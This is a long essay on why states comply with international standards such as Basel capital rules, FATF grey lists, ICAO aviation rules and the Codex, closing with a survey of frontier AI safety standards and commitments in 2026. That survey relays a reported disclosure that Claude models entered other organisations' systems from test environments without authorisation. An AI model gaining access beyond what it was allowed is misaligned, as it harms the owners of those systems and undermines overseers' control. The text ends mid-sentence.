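The United States made its conditions explicit in 1991, after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had operated through companies in several countries without any single supervisor seeing all of it. Under the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act, a foreign bank needs the Federal Reserve's approval to open a US branch. The Federal Reserve must normally find that a home supervisor oversees the bank's entire worldwide business, and it also considers the bank's capital. In 1992 the Basel Committee made a similar requirement one of its minimum standards, so that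 any host country could restrict banks whose home supervision was inadequate.

Congress relaxed the American test in 1996 to allow approval where the home authorities were still working towards such supervision. The Federal Reserve used this route in 2007 to let China Merchants Bank open a branch in New York. In 2012 it found for the first time that a Chinese bank met the full test, when it allowed the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China to buy an American bank. China had reformed its supervision in the meantime, but it had many domestic reasons to do so, and the prospect of American licences was at most one influence.

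### Why countries outside the Committee adopt Basel rules

More than 100 jurisdictions have adopted Basel standards to some degree, most of them without a seat on the Committee. This is partly because a country whose banks want licences to open branches in New York needs supervision that American officials recognise.

The cost of borrowing from foreign banks matters even to banks that never open abroad. Under EU law, a European bank can treat a loan to a foreign bank as a loan to a bank only if the European Commission considers that country's rules and supervision equivalent to the EU's. Otherwise it must treat the loan as one to an ordinary company. If this raises the risk weight on a loan of 100 million euros from 50% to 100%, the capital needed at an 8% ratio rises from 4 million to 8 million euros. The European bank will probably charge more for the loan or not make it.

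Many adopters, however, have few banks that want to expand abroad, so s is small for them. But C is also small if they only copy the text into law, so the adoption rule fits the paper compliance found in case studies of developing countries.

### Grey lists and the banks that enforce them

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts more pressure on governments than any of these bodies, although its standards are not binding either. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but most other countries have committed to its standards through regional bodies. Assessors from member states grade each country's laws and how well they work in practice.

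The FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to work with the FATF to fix their weaknesses. The blacklist is for those that are not cooperating, and the FATF calls on other countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures to them. In February 2021 the blacklist contained only Iran and North Korea, while the grey list contained 19 jurisdictions, including Panama, Morocco and the Cayman Islands (Kida and Paetzold 2021, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*).

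The FATF imposes no formal restrictions on grey-listed countries, but political scientist Julia Morse explained in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center why the list still hurts them. Regulators in rich countries require banks to know their customers and to examine risky ones more closely, and they fine banks that fail. Standard Chartered paid 1.1 billion dollars over money laundering and sanctions breaches. Banks therefore need a way to judge which customers are risky, and the FATF list is a clear one that they can feed into their models. Customers in listed countries face delays and higher costs, and some foreign banks cut ties altogether. Local banks then lobby their own government to adopt the standards, although the industry generally resists regulation.

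This is a market access condition that private banks apply, but it depends on the threat of government fines, without which few banks would turn away paying customers.

Morse's main evidence is how quickly laws changed. Fewer than ten countries had made terrorist financing a crime in 2001. Many passed laws after the attacks of 11 September, but these had large gaps. About 20 countries had strong laws in 2009, and more than 100 did in 2015. The FATF began issuing its current type of list in February 2010. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse concluded that listing led international banks to move resources away from the named states and significantly increased the number of states with such laws.

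Estimates of how much grey-listing affects flows of money vary widely. In an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, using a statistical technique to select control variables from a long list that included growth, interest rates and credit ratings. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, which would be 1.9 billion dollars a quarter for a country with a quarterly GDP of 25 billion. Inflows recovered sharply after the initial fall, which suggests that investors had overreacted.

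In the newer *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate a much smaller fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or 325 to 650 million dollars for the same country. They tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from adjustments that banks had already made during the FATF's evaluation. Their figure therefore leaves out part of the total cost, but it seems the better guide to the effect of the listing itself. They also found that countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This gives governments more reason to avoid being listed than to get off the list quickly.

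Other researchers doubt that markets explain the lists' influence. A 2009 study of 38 tax havens, reviewed by Kida and Paetzold, found little systematic effect on bank flows. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) also casts doubt on the market explanation. If these researchers are right, governments may be responding to embarrassment or to direct pressure from FATF members. Turkey, for instance, changed its policy after the FATF threatened to suspend its membership, according to Morse. But weak effects on capital do not rule out a market motive, because a government can act on the fear of losing capital even if the loss would have been small.

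None of these estimates shows that the lists reduce crime. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern financial flows, not money laundering itself. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. The FATF's current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, gives more weight to whether laws work in practice.

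### What the wider evidence on treaties adds

The largest review of whether international agreements work, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, 2022), found that trade and finance treaties are the exception. The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties, about 82 of which gave enough detail to combine statistically. These covered 53 treaties, Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?*. The researchers converted the results to a common scale so that they could compare outcomes as different as trade and child labour.

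One study found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour, though the study could not show that the treaty caused this.

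*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties outside trade and finance did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Reviews and published grades may still have an effect when foreign regulators and banks can act on them, as they can with a grade for an airline regulator or a financial system. Few can act in the same way on a human rights report. Poirier also said that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had formal enforcement. A likely reason is that these treaties give countries access to each other's markets, which those countries can withhold.

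The study covers only 53 of more than 250,000 existing treaties, and these are probably unrepresentative because researchers tend to study famous ones. Its findings also may not apply to the Basel accords and the FATF standards, which are not treaties. Later research does support the finding on trade. *Does WTO Promote Trade?*, an analysis of 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, found that the WTO increases trade on average, although the size of the effect depends heavily on how each study was designed. But an increase in trade does not by itself show compliance with a standard.

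States may sign agreements they would have followed anyway, which can make a treaty look more effective than it is. Suppose ten states sign a treaty and nine comply, while ten others stay out and only three behave the same way. If eight of the signatories would have complied without the treaty, it changed the behavior of only one state, not the six suggested by comparing the two groups.

Political scientists have debated whether treaties constrain countries or mainly attract those already willing to comply, using an IMF rule under which countries promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Earlier research had found that countries accepting the obligation generally kept it. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that these findings are hard to interpret without accounting for the conditions that led countries to sign. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International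 Treaties* (2005), accepted that the problem is real but disputed von Stein's statistical method, and added that a treaty can attract willing states and still hold them to their promise later.

The aviation cases are less open to this objection. India, Mexico and Thailand have belonged to the Chicago Convention since the 1940s, so joining it cannot explain why they improved their oversight when they did. India promised to hire 500 staff after an FAA warning. Mexico added money and 100 staff to its regulator to avoid a downgrade, according to *FAA-Herabstufung*, a report on the German site airliners.de.

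## When powerful states refuse or fall out

Mexico and Thailand improved their aviation oversight while the United States was restricting their airlines. No government has comparable power over the United States, and the final Basel III rules are an example of this problem. Restrictions also have much less effect between governments that have already stopped dealing with each other, as with Russia since 2022.

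### The American delay

American officials helped negotiate the final part of Basel III, which the Basel Committee agreed on in December 2017. Banks were to apply it from January 2023. American banks still do not, because US regulators have announced three versions of the rules and finished none of them.

The Federal Reserve and the two other federal agencies that supervise banks proposed the first version in July 2023, and banks campaigned against it, including with television advertisements. The Federal Reserve outlined a milder version in September 2024 but did not adopt it before the administration changed. In March 2026 the three agencies rescinded the 2023 proposal and issued new proposals, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The table's 2023 and 2024 estimates come from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal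 and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and its 2026 estimate comes from CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Version | Expected change in capital requirements |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Up 16% for the bank groups covered |
| September 2024 | Up 9% for the eight largest and most interconnected banks |
| March 2026 | Down about 5% |

The figures cover somewhat different groups of banks, so the gaps between them are approximate.

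An American rule can implement Basel III and still lower capital requirements, because existing American requirements exceed the international minimum in several ways. One is the "output floor" for banks that estimate risk with their own models, which usually produce lower figures than the regulators' standard formula. Basel III requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure from the standard formula, while American law sets the floor at 100%.

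Suppose the formula gives 100 billion dollars and the bank's model gives 60 billion. Under the Basel floor the bank must count 72.5 billion, so at an 8% ratio it needs 5.8 billion of capital. Under the American floor it must count the full 100 billion, so it needs 8 billion. Carney, the bankers' association executive who wants reviewers to count such extra requirements towards compliance, expected American regulators to keep the 100% floor when they adopted the new rules.

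Other extra requirements are shrinking. The agencies have begun to change the stress tests and a separate limit on large banks' total borrowing, according to Orrick's *Fed's Bowman plans to advance final phase of Basel III capital framework* (2026). The surcharge on the largest banks is also under revision. Once these changes take effect, Carney's argument that American rules are stricter overall will be weaker than it was in 2025.

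Domestic politics explains most of the delay. In December 2025 Andy Barr, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on banks, complained that American regulators had long forced banks to hold more capital than other countries' standards required. He said critics on both sides of politics had opposed the 2023 plan, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

The Federal Reserve has not renounced the agreement, however. In March 2026, a statement at its board meeting described the new proposals as bringing the country "closer to fulfilling" its 2017 commitment (Federal Reserve (2026)). On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder (2026)).

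The rules might not take effect soon even after a final vote. The March proposal did not include a start date (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). In June, banking and housing groups asked for a start no earlier than 2028, five years after the agreed date (Wolak, 2026, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*).

### How the delay spread

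Other large jurisdictions responded by slowing down. The EU applied most of the package from January 2025, but the European Commission twice postponed the rules on market risk, to January 2026 and then to January 2027. It did not want European banks to face tougher rules than their American competitors.

In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the whole package by a year, to January 2027, saying this would allow time for American plans to become clearer. The following month Canada, which had already adopted the rules, paused increases in its output floor towards 72.5% until further notice.

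Market risk rules are especially vulnerable because trading moves easily between financial centres. For example, a trade might earn a bank 12 million dollars a year and tie up 100 million of capital, a return of 12%. If new rules raise the capital to 150 million, the return falls to 8%. A New York bank still under the old rules would earn 12%, so it could offer the client a better price and take the business. A loan to a local bakery is much harder to move. On the Basel Committee's dashboard, the market risk rules lag far behind those on credit risk, which fits this explanation.

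Convenience may explain part of this delay, since European and British banks also disliked the rules and American hesitation gave their governments a respectable reason to wait. But the stated reason is plausible, and it is the reverse of the adoption process described in the previous section. A jurisdiction that had been ready to pay for compliance if its competitors did too became less willing once the largest competitor stopped.

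### What the Basel Committee could do

The Basel Committee used the few powers it has. It kept publishing the dashboard, which showed who was late. In May 2025, as Carney noted, it announced a "broad consensus" among members to go ahead with the final rules. It also decided that any member that has not published rules on risk-weighted assets by 1 January 2028 will be shown as non-compliant.

The United States could satisfy that last rule just by having the Federal Reserve and the other agencies publish final rules soon. It would then avoid the automatic mark even if its banks did not apply the rules until years later. The Committee's full review of those rules is not due until 2029.

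The Committee cannot overrule Congress, and because it decides by consensus, a collective statement condemning American delay would need American agreement. Byres, a former secretary general of the Committee, and Das wrote in 2024 that some members had resisted parts of Basel III because of national interests or pressure from their banks. They proposed using the peer reviews to monitor governments that roll back rules as well as those slow to adopt them. That would give outsiders better information, but someone would still have to act on it.

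In 1987 the United States and Britain could pressure Japan because its banks needed access to New York and London. In 2026 few regulators could credibly threaten to keep the largest American banks out of London or Frankfurt, because companies there depend on those banks to raise money. European and British regulators delayed their own rules instead.

### Soviet flights without ICAO

Hostile governments have often stayed out of an international body or left one, yet some have followed its technical rules for decades. The Soviet Union withdrew from the 1944 Chicago conference at the last moment, objecting to the invitations to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, and joined ICAO only in November 1970.

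In the meantime, the Soviet Union arranged flights one country at a time. It signed air agreements with the Scandinavian countries in 1956, Britain in 1957 and the United States in 1966. Pan American and Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, began flying between New York and Moscow in July 1968.

ICAO members also negotiate routes in pairs, but they can rely on the Chicago Convention to have their licences and aircraft certificates recognised by other members. The Soviet Union and its partners had to settle recognition separately. A state outside ICAO may have to do the same with each country it wants to fly to.

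Military secrecy made some of these arrangements awkward. The Soviet Union did not at first let foreign aircraft cross Siberia, the shortest route between Japan and Europe. When flights between Tokyo and Moscow began in 1967, Japan Airlines shared a Soviet aircraft flown by a Soviet crew. It could not use its own aircraft until 1970.

Aeroflot had built a large foreign network by the time the Soviet Union joined ICAO, and separate arrangements became more inconvenient with each new route. This probably influenced the decision to join more than any improvement in relations, since the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia only two years before.

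The Soviet Union remained a member of ICAO through a much worse crisis. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. ICAO investigated, and in May 1984 its Assembly adopted an amendment to the Chicago Convention, Article 3 *bis*, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Soviet Union took part. The amendment needed ratification by individual states and came into force only in 1998.

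### China inside the Basel Committee

China, by contrast, was absent from the Basel Committee because it had not been invited. The Committee consisted of rich industrial countries until March 2009, when it invited China, Russia, India, Brazil and three others. The financial crisis had persuaded the governments of the G20, the group of large economies, that the bodies setting financial rules needed wider membership.

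China has since been one of the more compliant members, at least in its written rules. The Basel Committee gave its capital rules the top grade in September 2013, then reviewed its liquidity rules in 2017 and its rules on stable funding and large exposures in 2019. China applied its version of the final Basel III package from January 2024, ahead of the EU, Britain and the United States. Its next review, on the leverage ratio, is due in the second quarter of 2027, alongside those of the United States and the EU.

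Despite its rivalry with the United States, China has adopted standards that Americans helped to write. It did so partly because its largest banks lend and borrow all over the world, and a recognised standard reassures their foreign partners and regulators. The government also wanted its banks to manage risk better.

The same reviews let Chinese officials assess Western rules. A member that stayed out of the Committee would lose that opportunity and its say in the next standard.

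### Russia after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 caused a more serious split. Western sanctions required leasing companies to take back the roughly 500 aircraft they had rented to Russian airlines. Russia kept most of them and changed its law to let airlines register them in Russia. Many were still registered in Bermuda or Ireland, whose authorities had suspended the aircraft's airworthiness certificates.

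Article 18 of the Chicago Convention bars an aircraft from being on two registers at once, so that exactly one authority is responsible for its safety. In June 2022 ICAO issued a significant safety concern about Russia and notified every member state.

China, which did not join the sanctions, reportedly refused to admit Russian airliners with double registration. It had reason to do so without taking Ukraine's side, because an aircraft without a valid certificate is a safety and insurance problem wherever it lands, and its owner might ask a local court to seize it. Russian airlines kept many of the disputed aircraft on domestic routes and paid to settle claims over others. In 2023, the leasing company AerCap received $645 million for 17 aircraft that Aeroflot and a sister airline had kept.

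ICAO's members also reduced Russia's influence, though Russia remained a member. In October 2022 Russia won 80 votes for a seat on the Council, six fewer than it needed, and it failed again in 2025. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had breached Article 3 *bis* when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia rejected the finding and appealed to the International Court of Justice.

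The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the standards for fighting money laundering, suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 on unusual terms. Russia could no longer take part in the organisation's decisions, but it still had to apply the standards and pay its dues, and it kept its place in the regional body for Eurasia. The organisation did not put Russia on its grey list or blacklist at that point, although Ukraine had asked it to.

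The break with Russia was more complete in banking. The Bank for International Settlements suspended the Russian central bank's access to meetings, and the Basel Committee has had no update on Russia's rules since September 2021. The Committee's last listed review of Russian capital and liquidity rules was in 2016, and its schedule of reviews through 2030 does not include Russia.

Russia still follows many of the technical rules, especially those that benefit it directly. In 2011 it switched from metres to feet for cruising altitudes so that aircraft no longer had to change height at its borders, and it has not switched back. Its airlines still fly to Turkey, China, India and the Gulf, where controllers and airports expect ICAO procedures. Russia's central bank has also kept capital ratios modelled on Basel's, with its own changes. These ratios are useful for supervising Russian banks even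 if no one in Basel reviews the results.

Russia has been less reliable in following rules that would deprive it of something it badly needed. Returning the leased aircraft would have grounded much of its civil fleet, so Russia broke the registration rule.

### The United States, the WHO and the Codex

The United States continued to participate in the Codex after it withdrew from the WHO in January 2026, because it still belongs to the FAO, the Codex's other parent body.

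In January 2026 the US government announced that it was leaving 66 international organisations. Officials at the FAO had worried about American membership during the review that led to the list. The FAO was not on the list, although President Trump left open the possibility of further withdrawals, according to Agri-Pulse's *White House says US leaving dozens of international organizations*.

More than 50 American farm and food organisations had signed the *Coalition letter encouraging continued U.S. membership in FAO*, published by NASDA, the association of state agriculture departments. They argued that American staff in Codex meetings help keep foreign markets open, and that competitors would write the standards if the United States left. Nobody could make the same commercial case for most of the WHO's work.

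The United States has remained active in Codex since the withdrawal. In *Meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2026), the U.S. Codex Office invited comments on draft American positions for the July session in Geneva and named the American delegate. At that session the Commission approved guidelines on relaxing food labelling rules in emergencies, according to Keller and Heckman's *Main Outcome of the 49th meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission*.

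The United States had proposed these guidelines. IBFAN's *Labelling guidelines pushed by the USA risk child health and survival* (2026) says the Americans dominated the talks and kept out any reference to WHO recommendations on marketing baby formula. IBFAN campaigns for breastfeeding and opposed the text, so "dominated" may be too strong. Still, the United States clearly had enough influence to get its proposal through after leaving the WHO.

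The US withdrawal from the WHO matters more for the science behind the standards. The United States had provided about 20% of the WHO's operating budget, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. The WHO holds that the withdrawal is incomplete until the United States pays $278 million in overdue fees. The WHO has cut its base budget for 2026–27 by 21%, according to Health Policy Watch's *Operational risks amidst WHO cuts*.

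JECFA, the Codex's scientific committee, relies mainly on voluntary contributions through the WHO. By September 2025, before the US withdrawal from the WHO was complete, the committee had postponed an assessment of dioxins and a meeting on veterinary drugs. Its October meeting was to cover only arsenic, according to Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025). The committee's staff blamed a large fall in donations and warned that later meetings might be shorter and less frequent. It is unclear how much of that fall came from the United States, because other donors also gave less.

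The FAO has added $500,000 for the Codex in 2026–27 to revive committees, publish texts and improve computer systems, but this money does not replace the missing assessments.

A shortage of assessments affects trade law too. In the beef hormones case, the scientific studies behind the Codex limits weakened the EU's defence more than the limits themselves did. If JECFA assesses fewer substances, the Codex will have fewer new limits for exporters to cite. Countries without their own scientists will lose most, while the United States can still assess a drug itself.

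### What kept rivals in

Aviation is best explained by the gains from coordination. The Soviet Union and the West disagreed about much else, but both wanted aircraft to avoid each other, and a state that left ICAO would still need ICAO's procedures to fly abroad. Other members also benefit from keeping a hostile state in ICAO. If Russia stopped publishing reliable information about its airspace, it would endanger foreign crews as well as its own.

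This may be why ICAO's members refused Russia a Council seat instead of trying to expel it. The Financial Action Task Force likewise took away Russia's vote. Both penalties reduced Russia's status without releasing it from the rules. The Basel Committee's members had less to lose from ending contact with Russia, since sanctions had already cut most large Russian banks off from their own.

Dependence on foreign markets seems to matter more for banking and food. China's banks needed to be acceptable abroad, and American farmers needed buyers. Dependence on one particular rival is less important than it might seem, because a state that quarrels with one group of countries usually wants to trade with another, and both groups may use the same standard. Russia lost most of its air links with the West in 2022, but China's refusal to admit doubtful aircraft still gave it a reason to settle some of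 the claims.

Low military stakes also helped, partly because governments designed the rules to keep them low. The Chicago Convention exempts military aircraft and lets each state control its own airspace, so the Soviet Union could join without opening its bases to inspectors. Bank capital rules and food limits also require governments to reveal little that a rival's armed forces would want. The downing of the Korean airliner showed that civil aviation still carries military risk, but the crisis did not force either side to reveal secrets or leave.

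In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with agreements because the agreements require little that they would not have done anyway. On this less flattering view, ICAO and the Basel Committee survive quarrels between powerful states because membership requires so little of those states.

High compliance can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. A state would make 9 units of effort without any standard. If a standard sets a target of 10, the state complies fully, but the standard has added only 1 unit. If a tougher standard sets a target of 30 and the state manages 20, an assessor would mark it non-compliant, although the standard has added 11.

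The American record on Basel III supports this explanation. The United States did not adopt the rules when they would have raised requirements by 16%, and the version it is close to adopting would lower requirements. The EU's hormone ban also fits. Even the 1988 accord, which did impose costs on Japanese banks, began as a proposal by the two governments with the most power over them.

The explanation is weaker elsewhere. China applied its version of the final Basel III package before its main Western rivals did, and the EU has applied most of the package at some cost to its banks. The explanation also doesn't account for why the Federal Reserve spent nine years trying to carry out an agreement it could have abandoned. A government that did not care about the standard would have had no reason to present a cut in capital requirements as progress towards it.

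## AI safety standards as they stand in late 2026

Countries that have fallen out can keep following a common standard only if one exists that they can all apply. Work on such standards is at an early stage for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, whose abilities may threaten public safety. Standards bodies have published or proposed several texts, and governments and companies signed a series of commitments in the autumn of 2026. Few of these documents define what counts as a failure.

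### Standards for organisations, tests and models

The best-established standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by ISO and the IEC, two bodies that write voluntary industrial standards. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and acting on the results, but not how an AI system should behave. Independent certifiers audit the organisation and decide whether to issue a certificate, which gives outsiders a clear yes or no about the organisation only.

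Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in 2026 the company disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems from test environments without authorisation. The certificate was never meant to rule out such incidents.

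Singapore has proposed a testing standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that would cover benchmarking (scoring a model on a fixed set of tasks) and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). More than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China, attended the April 2026 meeting in Singapore where the ISO/IEC committee on AI considered the proposal, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The aim is to make results reproducible and comparable. An outsider could then check whether a laboratory had followed the method, but a common method would not determine what score is good enough.

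INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards, is developing INCITS 594, a framework specifically for managing frontier AI risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. INCITS was still inviting participants in June 2026, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Until it publishes a draft, nobody can say how easy compliance would be to check.

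Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that follows one will be presumed to comply with the law, much as a country that conforms to the Codex is presumed to comply with WTO rules. The European Commission first asked for these standards by April 2025, but the draft on quality management did not go out for public comment until that October. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed waiting until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, largely because the standards were not ready.

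A separate code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers general-purpose models, including frontier ones. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties behind the code are binding. They began to apply to new models in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

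Under the safety chapter, a developer writes its own framework for the most serious risks, decides how much risk it will accept, and reports to the EU's AI Office when it releases a model. Officials can check whether the developer has done these things, but will find it much harder to show that it accepted too much risk. The clearest requirements are deadlines. A developer has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

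China has gone further in setting numerical pass marks. A national standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Its forerunner, a technical document from February 2024, required providers to test a service with at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The service also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was meant to refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

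The Chinese standard is formally a recommendation, but its requirements are binding in practice inside China because a company must register a public chatbot with the internet regulator and submit a safety assessment. The requirements mostly concern what a chatbot writes, such as banned political content or discrimination, not whether a model could break into a computer network. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which reached its second version in September 2025, discusses loss of human control, but only as guidance and without pass marks.

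| Text | Subject | Stage | Can an outsider get a yes or no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Published December 2023 | Yes, about the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | How to test generative AI | Proposal, April 2026 | Only on whether the tester followed the method |
| INCITS 594 | Managing frontier risks | Recruiting participants, June 2026 | Too early to say |
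| EU harmonised standards | High-risk systems | In preparation | That is the intention |
| EU code of practice | General-purpose models | Published July 2025 | Yes on reports and deadlines, rarely on whether a risk is acceptable |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Generative AI services in China | In effect since November 2025 | Yes, mostly about content |

### What governments and companies promised in autumn 2026

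On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement on frontier AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They called on companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but did not name any thresholds.

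*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number of signatories had reached 21 countries by the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The statement therefore lacked the two countries that matter most, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese.

Six American companies made a different set of promises on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

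1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

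Large banks organise their risk controls in much the same way. But banks must also meet a capital ratio, while the reported terms of the accord set no level of risk at which a company would have to stop.

The accord creates no legal duties, although its text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The White House announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, so high compliance would prove little about the accord's effect. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave the same warning about agreements in general.

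Three of the signatories, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also hope to launch a permanent standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. It would be modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

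FINRA, however, gets its power from the law. Most American brokers must belong to it to do business with the public, and a federal agency oversees it. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. The companies have not said how the new authority would enforce its standards. A company that lost its membership could presumably keep selling its models.

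About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in an open letter on 13 October that voluntary commitments were not enough. They called for an international body to oversee containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents, which should eventually become public. They also said developers should at first isolate such models from outside networks (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

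The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. It stayed open to new signatories, so the published lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four people from civil society organisations. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed three more states (Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain) and one fewer company, leaving out the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States or China. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this declaration and the White House accord.

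The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a shared public collection of testing tools and results. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training, and to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The strongest sentence in the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised. In a country whose authorities have done neither, the commitment does not yet require anything. The versions also differ on priorities, as the Élysée's French text and the Dutch text list verification among the urgent tasks, but the Canadian text omits it.

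On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A year is a short time to write a technical standard, but it may be enough for a framework. The conference that wrote the Chicago Convention in 1944 took just over five weeks, and ICAO then spent decades developing the standards.

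### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China agreed at a Washington summit in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Trump was lukewarm about going further. Rugaber and colleagues reported that he said a few days later, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

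Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews. That could eventually lead to a common testing method. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

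Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to communicate more about AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond the November 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

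The November agreement is a principle for armed forces and sets no requirements for the companies that build frontier models. It would also be hard to apply as a standard, because an officer counts as "involved" whether they spend ten seconds approving a machine's plan or a day rewriting it.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AI may be one of the harder subjects. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit there, said farm trade was relatively easy to advance compared with AI and chip controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

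### What an inspector could measure

A food inspector can compare a laboratory result with a residue limit, and a bank supervisor can check a capital ratio against the 8% minimum. Banks have not always calculated that ratio consistently, but everyone agrees on its purpose and that a higher ratio is safer.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation that a developer uses to train a model. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The calculation is simple:

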